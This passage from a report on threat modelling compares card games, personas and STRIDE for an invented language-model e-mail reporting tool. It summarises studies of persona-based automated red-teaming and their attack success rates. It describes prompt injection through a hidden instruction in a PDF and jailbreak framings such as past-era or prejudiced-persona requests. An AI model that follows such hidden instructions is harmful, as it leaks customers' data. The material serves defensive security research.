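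The study covered six student teams that spent about three months developing software for outside customers, 16 teams in a graduate security course, and several events with people from industry. Interviews and observation of the six teams gave strong evidence that the game led to useful discussions. At one company, the researchers saw contributions from people who had said beforehand that they did not know much. However, some students stayed passive, and others had too much influence on the result. The same problem is likely when a company invites a salesperson to play with five engineers.

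### Threats found and fixed

Tøndel and colleagues found strong evidence that the results of the game did not directly influence development in the six development teams. The graduate students, by contrast, named better security as a main benefit, and some reported that they had changed their requirements after playing. But those requirements were a course exercise, so changing one took much less work than changing finished software. The researchers did not study the game's effect on security at the companies.

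The negative result may be partly due to the projects. Four of the six had few security concerns, and one team, which was developing an algorithm, could not think of any features to rank. The two teams with obvious concerns sent only one person between them to the group interviews, so the interviews include little from the students who had most to gain from the game. A project with obvious security concerns, such as the reporting company's tool, would be a fairer test.

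Agile Stationery's *Case report* retells a case from a talk by Mark Vinkovits, in which engineers using Elevation of Privilege found a hidden threat in a component that distributes files across a network. The company sells the deck, and one case does not show how often sessions find such threats, or whether the same engineers would have found this one with a checklist.

The best figures on whether teams fix the threats they find come from Admincontrol, a software company that has used Cornucopia since 2023. Sydseter, who works there and contributes to the game, reports results from one large session a year and a small one for each sprint, a short period of planned development work. Developers took about three months on average to resolve issues from the small sessions, roughly the time between minor releases. Some issues from the annual sessions took nearly three years, and others remained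 unresolved. Staff rated the sessions 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.7 for relevance to their jobs.

Sydseter concludes that teams should hold short sessions often, since a long list of issues can sit in the backlog forever. This is plausible, but the large sessions may have raised harder problems. One component in the small sessions never got past the design stage, so its issues stayed open and distorted the average. Sydseter does not compare the results with those of a team that used a checklist or no method, and closing an issue does not prove that the remedy works. All the figures come from one company, and the published account does not separate issues about AI from the rest.

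## Personas in testing generative AI

A team can invent an adversary like Mike or Karin before the system exists. Once a language model is running, the team can also red-team it by sending it hostile or awkward messages to see how it responds. Traditionally, people write these messages. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of its 324 crowdworkers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not check whether a worker's background affected the attacks. *STAR* (2024) reports that most red-teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, although race, gender and region influence which outputs people find objectionable.

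Other researchers have automated the work by having one language model write attacks on another, which costs less and exposes fewer people to disturbing text. But these programs mostly varied the kind of harm and the style of attack, not the kind of person sending the message. Personas, which designers and security teams already used in discussions, offered a way to vary the sender too.

### Threat personas and testing personas

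A threat persona, such as a persona non grata, helps a team find weaknesses in a design, while a testing persona helps produce inputs for a model that already works. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes how red-teamers decide what to look for by using a threat model, which sets out assumptions about adversaries, their goals and the system's vulnerabilities.

As a threat persona, Karin, the invented market analyst, led to two misuse cases for the e-mail tool: hiding an instruction in a PDF, and phoning the sales staff to have a client's reports sent to her. She could also be a testing persona, a description that a language model uses to write hundreds of different PDFs. Testing the report writer on these PDFs would show how often it follows a hidden instruction, which a diagram cannot show. But the tests would not reveal the problem with the phone calls, because they only reach the model.

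Testing personas can also represent users who mean no harm. For example, a customer who writes in a hurry may receive another customer's figures without trying to.

The two kinds of persona need different measures of success. If 28% of the test prompts produce an unsafe answer, the model fails easily on those prompts. That percentage does not show what share of the system's threats the testers have found.

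### How PersonaTeaming changes a prompt

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds personas to RainbowPlus, an existing program for automated red-teaming. RainbowPlus starts from a "seed" prompt that asks for something harmful. A language model, called the mutator, rewrites the seed to fit a category of risk, such as discrimination, and a style of attack, such as misspelling. With PersonaTeaming, the mutator also receives a description of a person and must rewrite the prompt to reflect how that person would think and communicate.

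The researchers wrote four descriptions by hand, two of each type:

| | Expert red-teamer | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Main details | Name, age, occupation, location, professional background, behaviour | Name, age, sex, race, ethnicity, place, politics, religion, wealth, behaviour |
| Examples | A political strategist; a historian who uses selective evidence to defend controversial views | A stay-at-home mother who plans meals with AI; a yoga instructor who may distrust mainstream medicine |
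| Motive | Stated, such as shaping policy | No hostile motive |

"Expert red-teamer" is a slightly misleading label because neither expert tests AI systems for a living. They resemble personae non gratae, but have no particular system to attack. Their details are also sometimes inconsistent. For example, the strategist is 35 but has "over two decades" of experience.

The strategist's prompts tend to present a harmful request as campaign work, and the historian's set it in an earlier era. The mother's prompts may give concern for her family as the reason for asking. A harmless example for the e-mail tool might be rewording a blunt request for a competitor's figures as an anxious shopkeeper's question about whether similar shops pay less for their stock.

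The program can also generate a new persona to suit each seed:

1. A language model invents an expert or an ordinary user who might write effective variations of the seed.
2. A model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they suit the seed.
3. The program keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie.

The instructions for generating ordinary users had to be emphatic, because models tended to produce experts even when asked for everyday people.

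### Success and variety

In the first experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them, and judged whether the answers were unsafe. The seeds came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and were the same in every condition. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of 10 rewrites, or 2,000 prompts. The two main measures were:

- Attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ attempted attacks
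- Diversity = 1 − Self-BLEU, a measure of how many words the prompts share

A follow-up paper, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), added five target models: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. GPT-4o remained the mutator and judge. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and the averages for all six models.

| Condition | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Diversity, six models |
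|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.60 |
| With political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.50 |
| With historian | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.54 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.53 |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.61 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| With generated users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

The last column averages the follow-up's per-model diversity scores, because some of its printed averages do not match those scores. For example, the printed average for the strategist is 0.553, but the six scores average 0.50.

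Prompts written with the fixed experts succeeded more often but were less varied. Generated experts increased both success and variety, though variety only slightly. Their success rate was higher than the baseline on five of the six models and equal to it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Generated users produced the most varied prompts but succeeded only slightly more often than RainbowPlus alone.

The fixed ordinary-user personas looked useful in the first experiment, but on average they did worse than the baseline across six models. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models and say that these personas are effective on smaller ones. Their tables do not support this, because neither persona beat the baseline on any of the three smaller models, while the mother persona beat it on GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model.

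The diversity score only measures wording. Two prompts that seek the same harm in different words look diverse, and a fixed persona lowers the score by repeatedly mentioning the same job. Deng and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares each successful prompt with the most similar unsuccessful one. They represent both prompts as lists of numbers that capture meaning, subtract one from the other, and calculate the average distance between these differences. On GPT-4o, the historian scored 0.96 by this measure and RainbowPlus alone scored 0.92, so the historian's successful attacks were no less varied, although their wording was less diverse. Generated users again scored highest, at 1.11.

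### What the personas contribute

The historian persona may succeed partly because it leads the mutator to constantly use RainbowPlus's existing attack style of placing requests in the past. Even for the stay-at-home mother, six of the ten terms most typical of successful prompts concern history, such as "1920s" and "prohibition era". Only a few, such as "homemade", plausibly come from her description.

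The researchers also tried generated personas without RainbowPlus's risk categories and attack styles. On GPT-4o, attacks using expert personas succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 23% when the categories were included. Attacks using user personas succeeded 8% of the time, below the baseline. On the larger Qwen model, the user personas' diversity score was only 0.10. A fixed list of categories and styles therefore still helped.

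Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and objectives make attacks succeed, and that details such as age, job and family make attacks more varied. This would fit the persona non grata method, which starts with motive. However, the expert personas also had manipulation skills that the ordinary user personas lacked, so motive may not be why their attacks succeeded. A better test would be to give the yoga instructor a motive and change nothing else.

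The researchers also acknowledge that the language model they used as a judge may assess subjective harms poorly, including bias against marginalised groups, and they did not have people check its labels. They report no margin of error for the success rates, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. Another method, described in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), also achieved higher success rates with personas, so the main result is less likely to be peculiar to RainbowPlus.

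### Eleven practitioners try the method

For the follow-up, the researchers also built PersonaTeaming Playground, a tool in which users write their own personas in free text, choose seed prompts, and edit the rewritten prompts. If users get stuck, the tool suggests further changes based on the persona.

Eleven people who evaluate and red-team generative AI in industry tried it while thinking aloud. They first spent about 10 minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand, then another 10 using ready-made risk categories and attack styles. Finally, they spent about 30 minutes with personas and answered interview questions.

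All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their hobbies and personal background. When participants invented someone else, they focused on expertise. One, for example, created a multilingual spy. Writing in the first person made participants more reluctant to pursue harmful content. One said that "I" felt too close and that the third person felt "more like an experiment".

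All participants received prompts from their own personas that they would not have thought of, and they valued these surprises. Several adapted the tool's suggestions to get out of a repetitive line of attack. Participants found the persona prompts more natural than those from the fixed categories, and one described the work as closer to "collaborative brainstorming" than to attacking a model.

They were less confident that the prompts imitated real people well. They broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers or try to produce realistic data. One observed that most prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Another wanted the tool to work out what a persona would care about, because the prompts for a journalist did not reflect goals such as protecting sources. Three wanted the tool to include examples from real incidents.

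Participants who edited more of the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers conclude that refining prompts is probably more productive than writing more personas. But participants had only half an hour, so those who wrote many personas had less time to edit. Those whose attacks were nearly working also had more reason to keep editing. One participant's results also seem to be reported inconsistently, with no successful attacks in the count but one described in another passage.

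The study cannot show that personas work better than categories. All participants used the methods in the same order, so they had already practised for 20 minutes when they reached the personas. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and their recruitment of participants through their own network.

### Stereotypes in place of people

A language model asked to write as a retiree or a blind customer may reproduce what others think of such people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) attributes this to how developers train models. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when it names a group, the writer is often an outsider. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which favours one typical answer over the range that real people would give.

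One study tested whether language models playing a member of a social group answer more like actual members or like outsiders imitating them. It used 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models. One question was what it is like to have a particular identity in American society. With four models and six measures of similarity, each identity had 24 comparisons. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons when they wrote as someone with impaired vision, and in 16 when they wrote as a non-binary person. Asked about immigration, GPT-4 in the role of someone with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

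The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. But the researchers did not find the same misportrayal in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

These experiments used models from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones, but *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) still found that models often stereotyped non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. The wording of the prompt made a considerable difference, and indicating ethnicity by surname seemed a promising way to reduce bias. Writing personas by hand does not avoid the problem, because people stereotype too. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote about themselves or imagined being of another race, and the descriptions of imagined Black characters contained the most stereotypes.

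### Identity as a test condition

Deng and colleagues accept that their personas can be stereotypical and do not claim that they represent real people. They treat an identity as "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model". They want to know whether a model's safeguards hold when the same request comes from a rural retiree or someone writing in a second language. A failure is a fault in the model, not evidence that retirees are dangerous. They recommend also reporting the personas that did not produce harm, so that nobody reads the results as a ranking of identities.

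The reply answers the charge that the method treats groups as suspects, but it describes the experiment less accurately, because PersonaTeaming does not keep the request the same. The mutator must turn each seed into a "new creative and harmful question", so the mother and the yoga instructor may ask for different things. A difference in their success rates could come from the requests rather than from how the model treats the two women. To test for unequal treatment, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change only how the person writes.

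Stereotyped prompts can still expose real faults. If a clichéd message makes a model give dangerous instructions, those instructions are as dangerous as if a real person had asked. A safe response is weaker evidence, because a model that responds safely to an invented retiree may still fail with real retirees, who write differently.

Wang and colleagues also consider invented personas easier to justify when the aim is to widen the range of answers rather than replace people. But their results cast doubt on using race or religion for this purpose. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without sensitive demographic traits. On three of them, random personas with everyday details, such as a cat's name or a favourite meal, tended to do best. The guidelines in the follow-up paper similarly advise testers to describe a person's situation, such as working nights or caring for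 a parent, instead of what a group is supposedly like.

For high-stakes uses, the guidelines also call for someone from the community to review the persona or help write it. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers and specialists assessed generated personas of people with Down syndrome. Such reviewers can notice mistakes that a developer would miss, but they are also outside the community. Wang and colleagues point out that carers and relatives of autistic people have sometimes argued for medical treatment when autistic people preferred accommodation and less stigma.

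### When the people do the testing

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had 20 people attack models themselves. The participants had studied at South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whose students and graduates are stereotyped as less able. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express this stereotype. They rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

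The testers' most common tactic was to give the model a prejudiced persona, which worked in 26 of 37 attempts. They knew from their own lives what such a character might say, including things an outsider might not think of. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked the model to imagine such a parent talking to a friend after interviewing a tutor.

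Participants' distress rose sharply during the task, and they felt worse about how others saw their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants gained a sense of agency from protecting others.

The study had no comparison group of outsiders or generated personas, so it does not show how many more problems lived experience reveals. Its evidence of distress also supports some use of invented personas. Wang and colleagues give the risk of exposing people to distressing content as one reason to use a model instead, and generated personas can be used to send thousands of offensive prompts that no one has to write.

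The reporting company could test the e-mail tool on messages its customers have already sent, with their permission, including those in clumsy English. It may then not need to invent personas for ordinary customers. Invented personas would be more useful for people the company has no messages from, such as a rival posing as a customer.

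## Combining cards, personas and STRIDE in one process

A company with time for more than one session could use a card discussion to raise a wide range of concerns, then check the diagram with STRIDE to find where each could occur and any the discussion missed. The cards and personas also supply the attackers and motives that STRIDE leaves out.

*ISADM* (2025) illustrates that gap with an attack on Bangladesh Bank. A STRIDE analysis would list spoofing of the bank's e-mail and tampering with its payment server, but it would not show that phishing is the most common way into banks. The paper adds ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, and reports that the combination picked out the techniques used against the bank, though this is easier to do after an attack than before it.

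The 2026 study of the e-mail reporting tool provides a similar hint. Two of the three methods scored slightly higher than ADMIn for finding threats that arise between people and technology. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this is because both methods explicitly consider who might attack.

### When combining helps

Combining cards, personas and STRIDE finds more threats than the best single method only if the methods miss different threats. The findings must also not get lost when the people who raise them hand them over to the people who can fix them.

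Suppose the e-mail tool has 20 real threats, and a card session finds 6 of them and a STRIDE session finds 7. If the STRIDE session finds all 6 of the card threats, the cards add nothing. If the two sets don't overlap, the company has found 13 threats. If the sets are unrelated, the expected total is 7 + 6 × 13/20, or about 11. Losing half the card findings because nobody wrote them down properly would reduce that to about 9.

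The Software Engineering Institute's comparison gives some evidence that the methods miss different threats. According to Mead, teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat. Taken together, the card sessions had the widest coverage, so adding cards to STRIDE looks more promising than adding STRIDE to many card sessions, though a company will probably hold only one or two.

Repeating one method might also work. STRIDE teams' results varied too, so a second STRIDE session with different people could add as much as a card session. A fair test would give both approaches the same number of hours.

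In their 2018 white paper, Shevchenko and colleagues write that combinations of methods "seemed to perform better" on systems that join software and hardware. They also say that every case study they reviewed used more than one method, so there are no single-method results to compare with the combinations.

### The steps of hTMM

The institute's researchers designed the Hybrid Threat Modeling Method (hTMM) after their comparison produced no clear winner. They first considered running Security Cards followed by personae non gratae. But each was a complete method, and CMU's 2018 blog post *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* explains that the two had different inputs and outputs, so the researchers took parts of each, as the table shows.

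| Step | What the team does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather information | Agrees on definitions, states a business goal, lists assets and security goals, and collects documents about the system | SQUARE, a method for writing security requirements |
| 2. Brainstorm | Sorts the cards, then records what an attack could harm, who might attack, and how | Security Cards, with personae non gratae for the attackers |
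| 3. Prune | Discards personae who are unlikely or have no realistic attack, and writes misuse cases for the rest | Personae non gratae |
| 4. Record | Enters each threat's actor, purpose, target, action, result, impact and type | Personae for the actor and purpose, STRIDE for types such as spoofing |
| 5. Assess risk | Carries out a formal risk assessment and any remaining work on requirements | A separate risk method, and SQUARE |

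Step 2 needs people from at least three groups: users or purchasers, engineers, and security experts. For every attack they think of, they check whether one of their personae could carry it out. If none could, they consider adding one who could.

Horowitz and colleagues describe the cards as a way to generate many ideas and the personae as a way to remove the poor ones. They worried that the team might repeat work, since it describes attackers in step 2 and returns to them in step 3. They hoped pilot projects would settle this.

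In hTMM, the team uses STRIDE only to label threats it has already found. Shevchenko and colleagues list hTMM among the methods that use data flow diagrams, but none of its published steps has the team check a diagram element by element. A company that wants STRIDE's systematic check has to add it, as in the e-mail example below.

The pruning step could also remove accidents. In Horowitz and colleagues' version, the team prunes personae, whereas in CMU's later wording it prunes attacks whose personae are unlikely. A language model that invents a sales figure has no persona behind it, so a team following the later wording strictly might drop the problem. The form in step 4 can still record it, because the actor can be anyone or anything that starts the attack ("who or what"). The simplest precaution is to keep accidents on a separate list that the team doesn't prune by persona.

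### The flood-relief drones

Horowitz and colleagues tried hTMM on an imagined swarm of drones delivering emergency supplies after a flood. They began by rating how much different people would add to the brainstorming. They rated the drone designer, pilot, telecommunications expert and threat modeller high, and the local government official low, because he would know what the drones carried and when they flew but have no technical knowledge of them.

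That rating fits poorly with the purpose of the cards. A thief would want to know which drone carries medicine and when it leaves. The official might also know which villages could not wait for a second delivery. The list included nobody from a flooded area, and Horowitz and colleagues do not describe a session with any of the people they rated.

They then ranked four cards in each dimension:

| Dimension | Ranking |
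|---|---|
| Human Impact | Emotional wellbeing, physical wellbeing, relationships, unusual impacts |
| Adversary's Motivations | Money, warfare, politics, unusual motivations |
| Adversary's Resources | Expertise, inside knowledge, money, inside capabilities |
| Adversary's Methods | Physical attack, technological attack, multiphase attack, manipulation or coercion |

They put distress above the physical effects of missing food and medicine, an order that a doctor in the flooded area would probably reverse.

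The pruned list had four personas: a hacker, a pilot who reroutes the drone, a pirate who captures it as it descends to deliver, and a reverse engineer who alters its parts. Each has a title, a threat and a risk rating, but no description of goals or skills like the one Mead gave for Mike, the sewage saboteur. Horowitz and colleagues rated the first three as high risks, yet the detailed record in step 4 covers only the hacker, who attacks the navigation software or jams the signals. It omits the pirate, although money ranked first among the motivations and stealing a drone full of supplies is an obvious way to make money.

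The last step gives rough upper limits for losses, from about $20,000 for a few lost drones to about $1 million for a failed mission. It does not estimate how often these losses would occur, so the company could not use the figures to rank the risks.

The example shows that someone can follow the steps from beginning to end, but also that a threat can be dropped by mistake within a single method, before any handover to another team. Horowitz and colleagues asked for a tool with drop-down lists, and software that carried every surviving persona forward to the next form would have kept the pirate in the analysis.

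### Why the trials settled little

The institute next applied hTMM to a real, medium-sized project. The project's managers had the method tailored to their own interests. They gave feedback on that version, but Mead says the case did not support broader conclusions.

Neither trial compared hTMM with another method or measured how many threats it missed. Horowitz and colleagues planned useful measurements, including how many issues each stakeholder group raised and how many ideas the team dropped between steps 2 and 3, but the published account of the drone trial reports neither of these. Shevchenko and colleagues call the hTMM study inconclusive, yet in the same white paper they rate the method's results as consistent, which the trials do not show.

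The institute was already teaching hTMM in 2017. Mead's course presented it as a fourth method alongside STRIDE, cards and personas, with case studies on drones, an implanted defibrillator and aircraft maintenance.

Mead proposed in 2021 that hTMM be tried on a system that uses machine learning, but there seems to be no published account of anyone doing so. Beckman (2025) gave a talk at *LinuxFest Northwest* on applying the method, though the talk's announcement does not mention machine learning. Mead's slides describe a student project that built a website for testing image models against adversarial examples, but the project did not use hTMM.

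### From a salesperson's concern to a test

The example below adds a STRIDE check to hTMM and applies the combined method to the e-mail tool. The people, threats and tests are invented, but the names of the processes and flows come from Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

In the card session, a salesperson said that the company could lose two competing customers if one saw the other's figures. The team connected this with Karin, the market analyst who hides an instruction in a PDF. The table shows how this concern becomes a task an engineer can do.

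| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | A customer sees a competitor's figures in a report. |
| Actor and purpose | Karin, registered under a friend's shop, wants to win back a client. |
| Target | The client's recent orders |
| Action and result | A hidden instruction makes the model add the orders to the shop's report. |
| Impact | High: the company could lose both customers. |
| Diagram element | Customer Report Generation, which receives authorisation data and pre-processed records |
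| STRIDE category | Elevation of privilege at the process, leading to information disclosure in the customer report |
| Test | Request the client's record with the shop's authorisation data, and expect a refusal. |
| Mitigation | The process can fetch only the record of the customer who will receive the report. |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for report generation |

The test in the table is more useful than testing the model itself, because the software should refuse the request every time, whatever the model does. To test the model, the team could put a distinctive number in the client's record, send 200 PDFs with hidden instructions from the shop's account, and look for the number in the reports. If it never appeared, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that no failures in *n* independent trials gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* with 95%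 confidence. Even a low leak rate matters because Karin can send more than one PDF.

Another problem could start earlier in the flow, because report generation receives its records from Customer Record Pre-Processing, which also uses a language model. If that step mixes two customers' data, the client's orders could arrive inside a record that the shop is entitled to see, and the restriction would not stop them. So the engineer also needs to test pre-processing with two customers' records and check that each output contains data from only one customer.

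Some concerns don't match any element on the diagram. Karin's other plan was to ring the sales office and change the address for the client's reports. If the engineers only look for matching elements, they will find none and may close the ticket. They should add the sales staff and a flow for changes of address to the part of the diagram that covers customer registration. The threat then falls under spoofing, and a colleague can test the defence by telephoning and pretending to be a customer.

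### From a STRIDE finding to the people affected

The second illustration starts from the diagram. All three methods in the 2026 study identified PDF Processing and Customer Report Generation as targets for denial of service. Both use a model heavily and depend on input that outsiders control. The engineers record that a very large PDF could tie up the model for an afternoon, and they rate the impact low because the tool would recover by evening.

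They then take the finding back to the people from the card session. The salesperson says one grocer relies on the report to place his weekly order at five on Thursdays. The lawyer says some contracts promise delivery by a certain hour. Daniel, the account manager who approves reports, says a long interruption would leave him with 50 reports at once, and he would probably approve them without reading them properly.

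The engineers had planned to limit the size of PDFs. They now also put urgent reports first after an interruption, and raise the impact rating to medium. Daniel's answer matters more because it shows how a delay could let invented figures reach customers. All three methods had missed this misinformation threat, which came to light when somebody followed up a routine finding by asking who would have to clear the backlog.

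Telling Daniel to be careful would be a weak defence. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend going beyond training to measures that work while people use a model's output. For example, the approval screen could require Daniel to open the source of one figure before he approves a report, and warn him when he approves reports unusually fast.

### Which should come first

If the card session comes first, the team can start before it has a diagram. The discussion can also improve the diagram. The telephone calls would be on it before the STRIDE check began, and the engineers would know which customers' records to examine most closely.

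It also protects the contributions of people without technical knowledge. If the session opens with 57 numbered threats, a salesperson may spend two hours commenting on the engineers' list and never mention the telephone.

The reverse order suits a system that already exists, such as the e-mail tool, because the diagram is ready. It can also alert non-technical staff to failures they do not know about, such as invented figures. But starting with STRIDE leaves any omissions in the diagram uncorrected until the end, when engineers may be reluctant to reopen the analysis.

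No published experiment seems to have compared the two orders. For the e-mail tool, a reasonable compromise would start with an engineer explaining for ten minutes how language models fail, without listing threats to this system. The card session would follow, then the STRIDE check, then a short meeting to take the technical findings back to the people from the card session.

### People and hours

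Shevchenko and colleagues rate STRIDE and hTMM as high in time and effort, and cards and personae as medium, but they give no hours. The estimates below are invented to show where the time might go. For STRIDE, they cover only the four processes and eleven flows in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' analysis. This gives 4 × 6 + 11 × 3 = 57 element-category pairs, each assumed to take ten minutes.

| Activity | People | Hours each | Person-hours |
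|---|---|---|---|
| Card session | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Pruning personae and writing misuse cases | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Placing the findings on the diagram | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| STRIDE check | 2 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Meeting to review the STRIDE findings | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **47** |

The combined process takes about two and a half times as many person-hours as the STRIDE check alone. Checking all 166 pairs in the full diagram would raise the total to about 83 person-hours.

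The misuse cases could easily take longer than this, since writing them halved the number of threats Scandariato and colleagues' students covered per hour. The company could save time by writing full misuse cases only for threats it might act on, and one sentence for each of the others.

Cutting the last meeting would save six person-hours but would remove the step that led from a late report to the danger of false ones. If the company does not have time for the whole process, it would probably do better to keep both discussions and check fewer parts of the diagram. It should choose those parts after the card session, because the telephone calls lie outside the four processes.

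### Software that drafts the STRIDE list

The STRIDE check is the largest item in the table, so drafting it with software could free time for discussion. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield for organisations that think they lack the money or expertise for threat modelling. The user describes the system, its technologies and its industry. A language model then lists threats under the six STRIDE categories and links them to ATT&CK techniques. The tool also draws on current vulnerability and attack data and suggests risk scores, mitigations and tests.

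Grofsky compared over 8,000 threats generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o with 243 expert-written threats from 15 case studies. He tested three hypotheses:

- **Readability:** AegisShield's descriptions were significantly less complex than the experts'.
- **Similarity:** The generated threats were significantly close in meaning to the experts', measured with software that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.
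- **Links to ATT&CK:** The tool successfully linked 85.4% of threats to a known technique.

Readable descriptions would help the combined process because a salesperson who can understand a STRIDE finding is more likely to know which customer it would hurt.

The other two results are weaker evidence of the list's quality. A generated threat can be worded like an expert's and still be wrong for the part of the system where it appears. Similarity also does not measure recall, because many generated threats can resemble the same expert threat while other expert threats have no match. Scoring by similarity could even penalise an unusual threat that the experts overlooked. A link to ATT&CK shows that attackers use such a technique somewhere, but not that it would work on this system.

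Grofsky also wanted to learn whether AegisShield speeds up the search for threats. He briefly compares its time with that of conventional STRIDE, but none of the three hypotheses concerns time. He acknowledges that users still need basic cybersecurity knowledge to interpret the results.

For the e-mail tool, the software's draft would save time only if the number of threats per pair, multiplied by the minutes the two engineers needed to check each one, were less than ten. If the software wrote one threat for each of the 57 pairs and each took four minutes to check, the review would take 7.6 person-hours instead of 19. The 11.4 person-hours saved would be nearly enough for another card session. With three threats per pair, the review would take 22.8 person-hours, longer than doing the work by hand.

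Engineers could speed up the review by accepting whatever sounds plausible, and clear writing might make that more tempting. They would then save hours by doing less of the checking the company wanted from STRIDE.

Because a STRIDE draft takes only minutes to produce, it is also easy to start with STRIDE by default, and someone will be tempted to hand out the draft at the beginning of the card session. The company would do better to hold it back until the salesperson and the lawyer have given their own answers, and to schedule the extra discussion before the engineers fill the time with other work.
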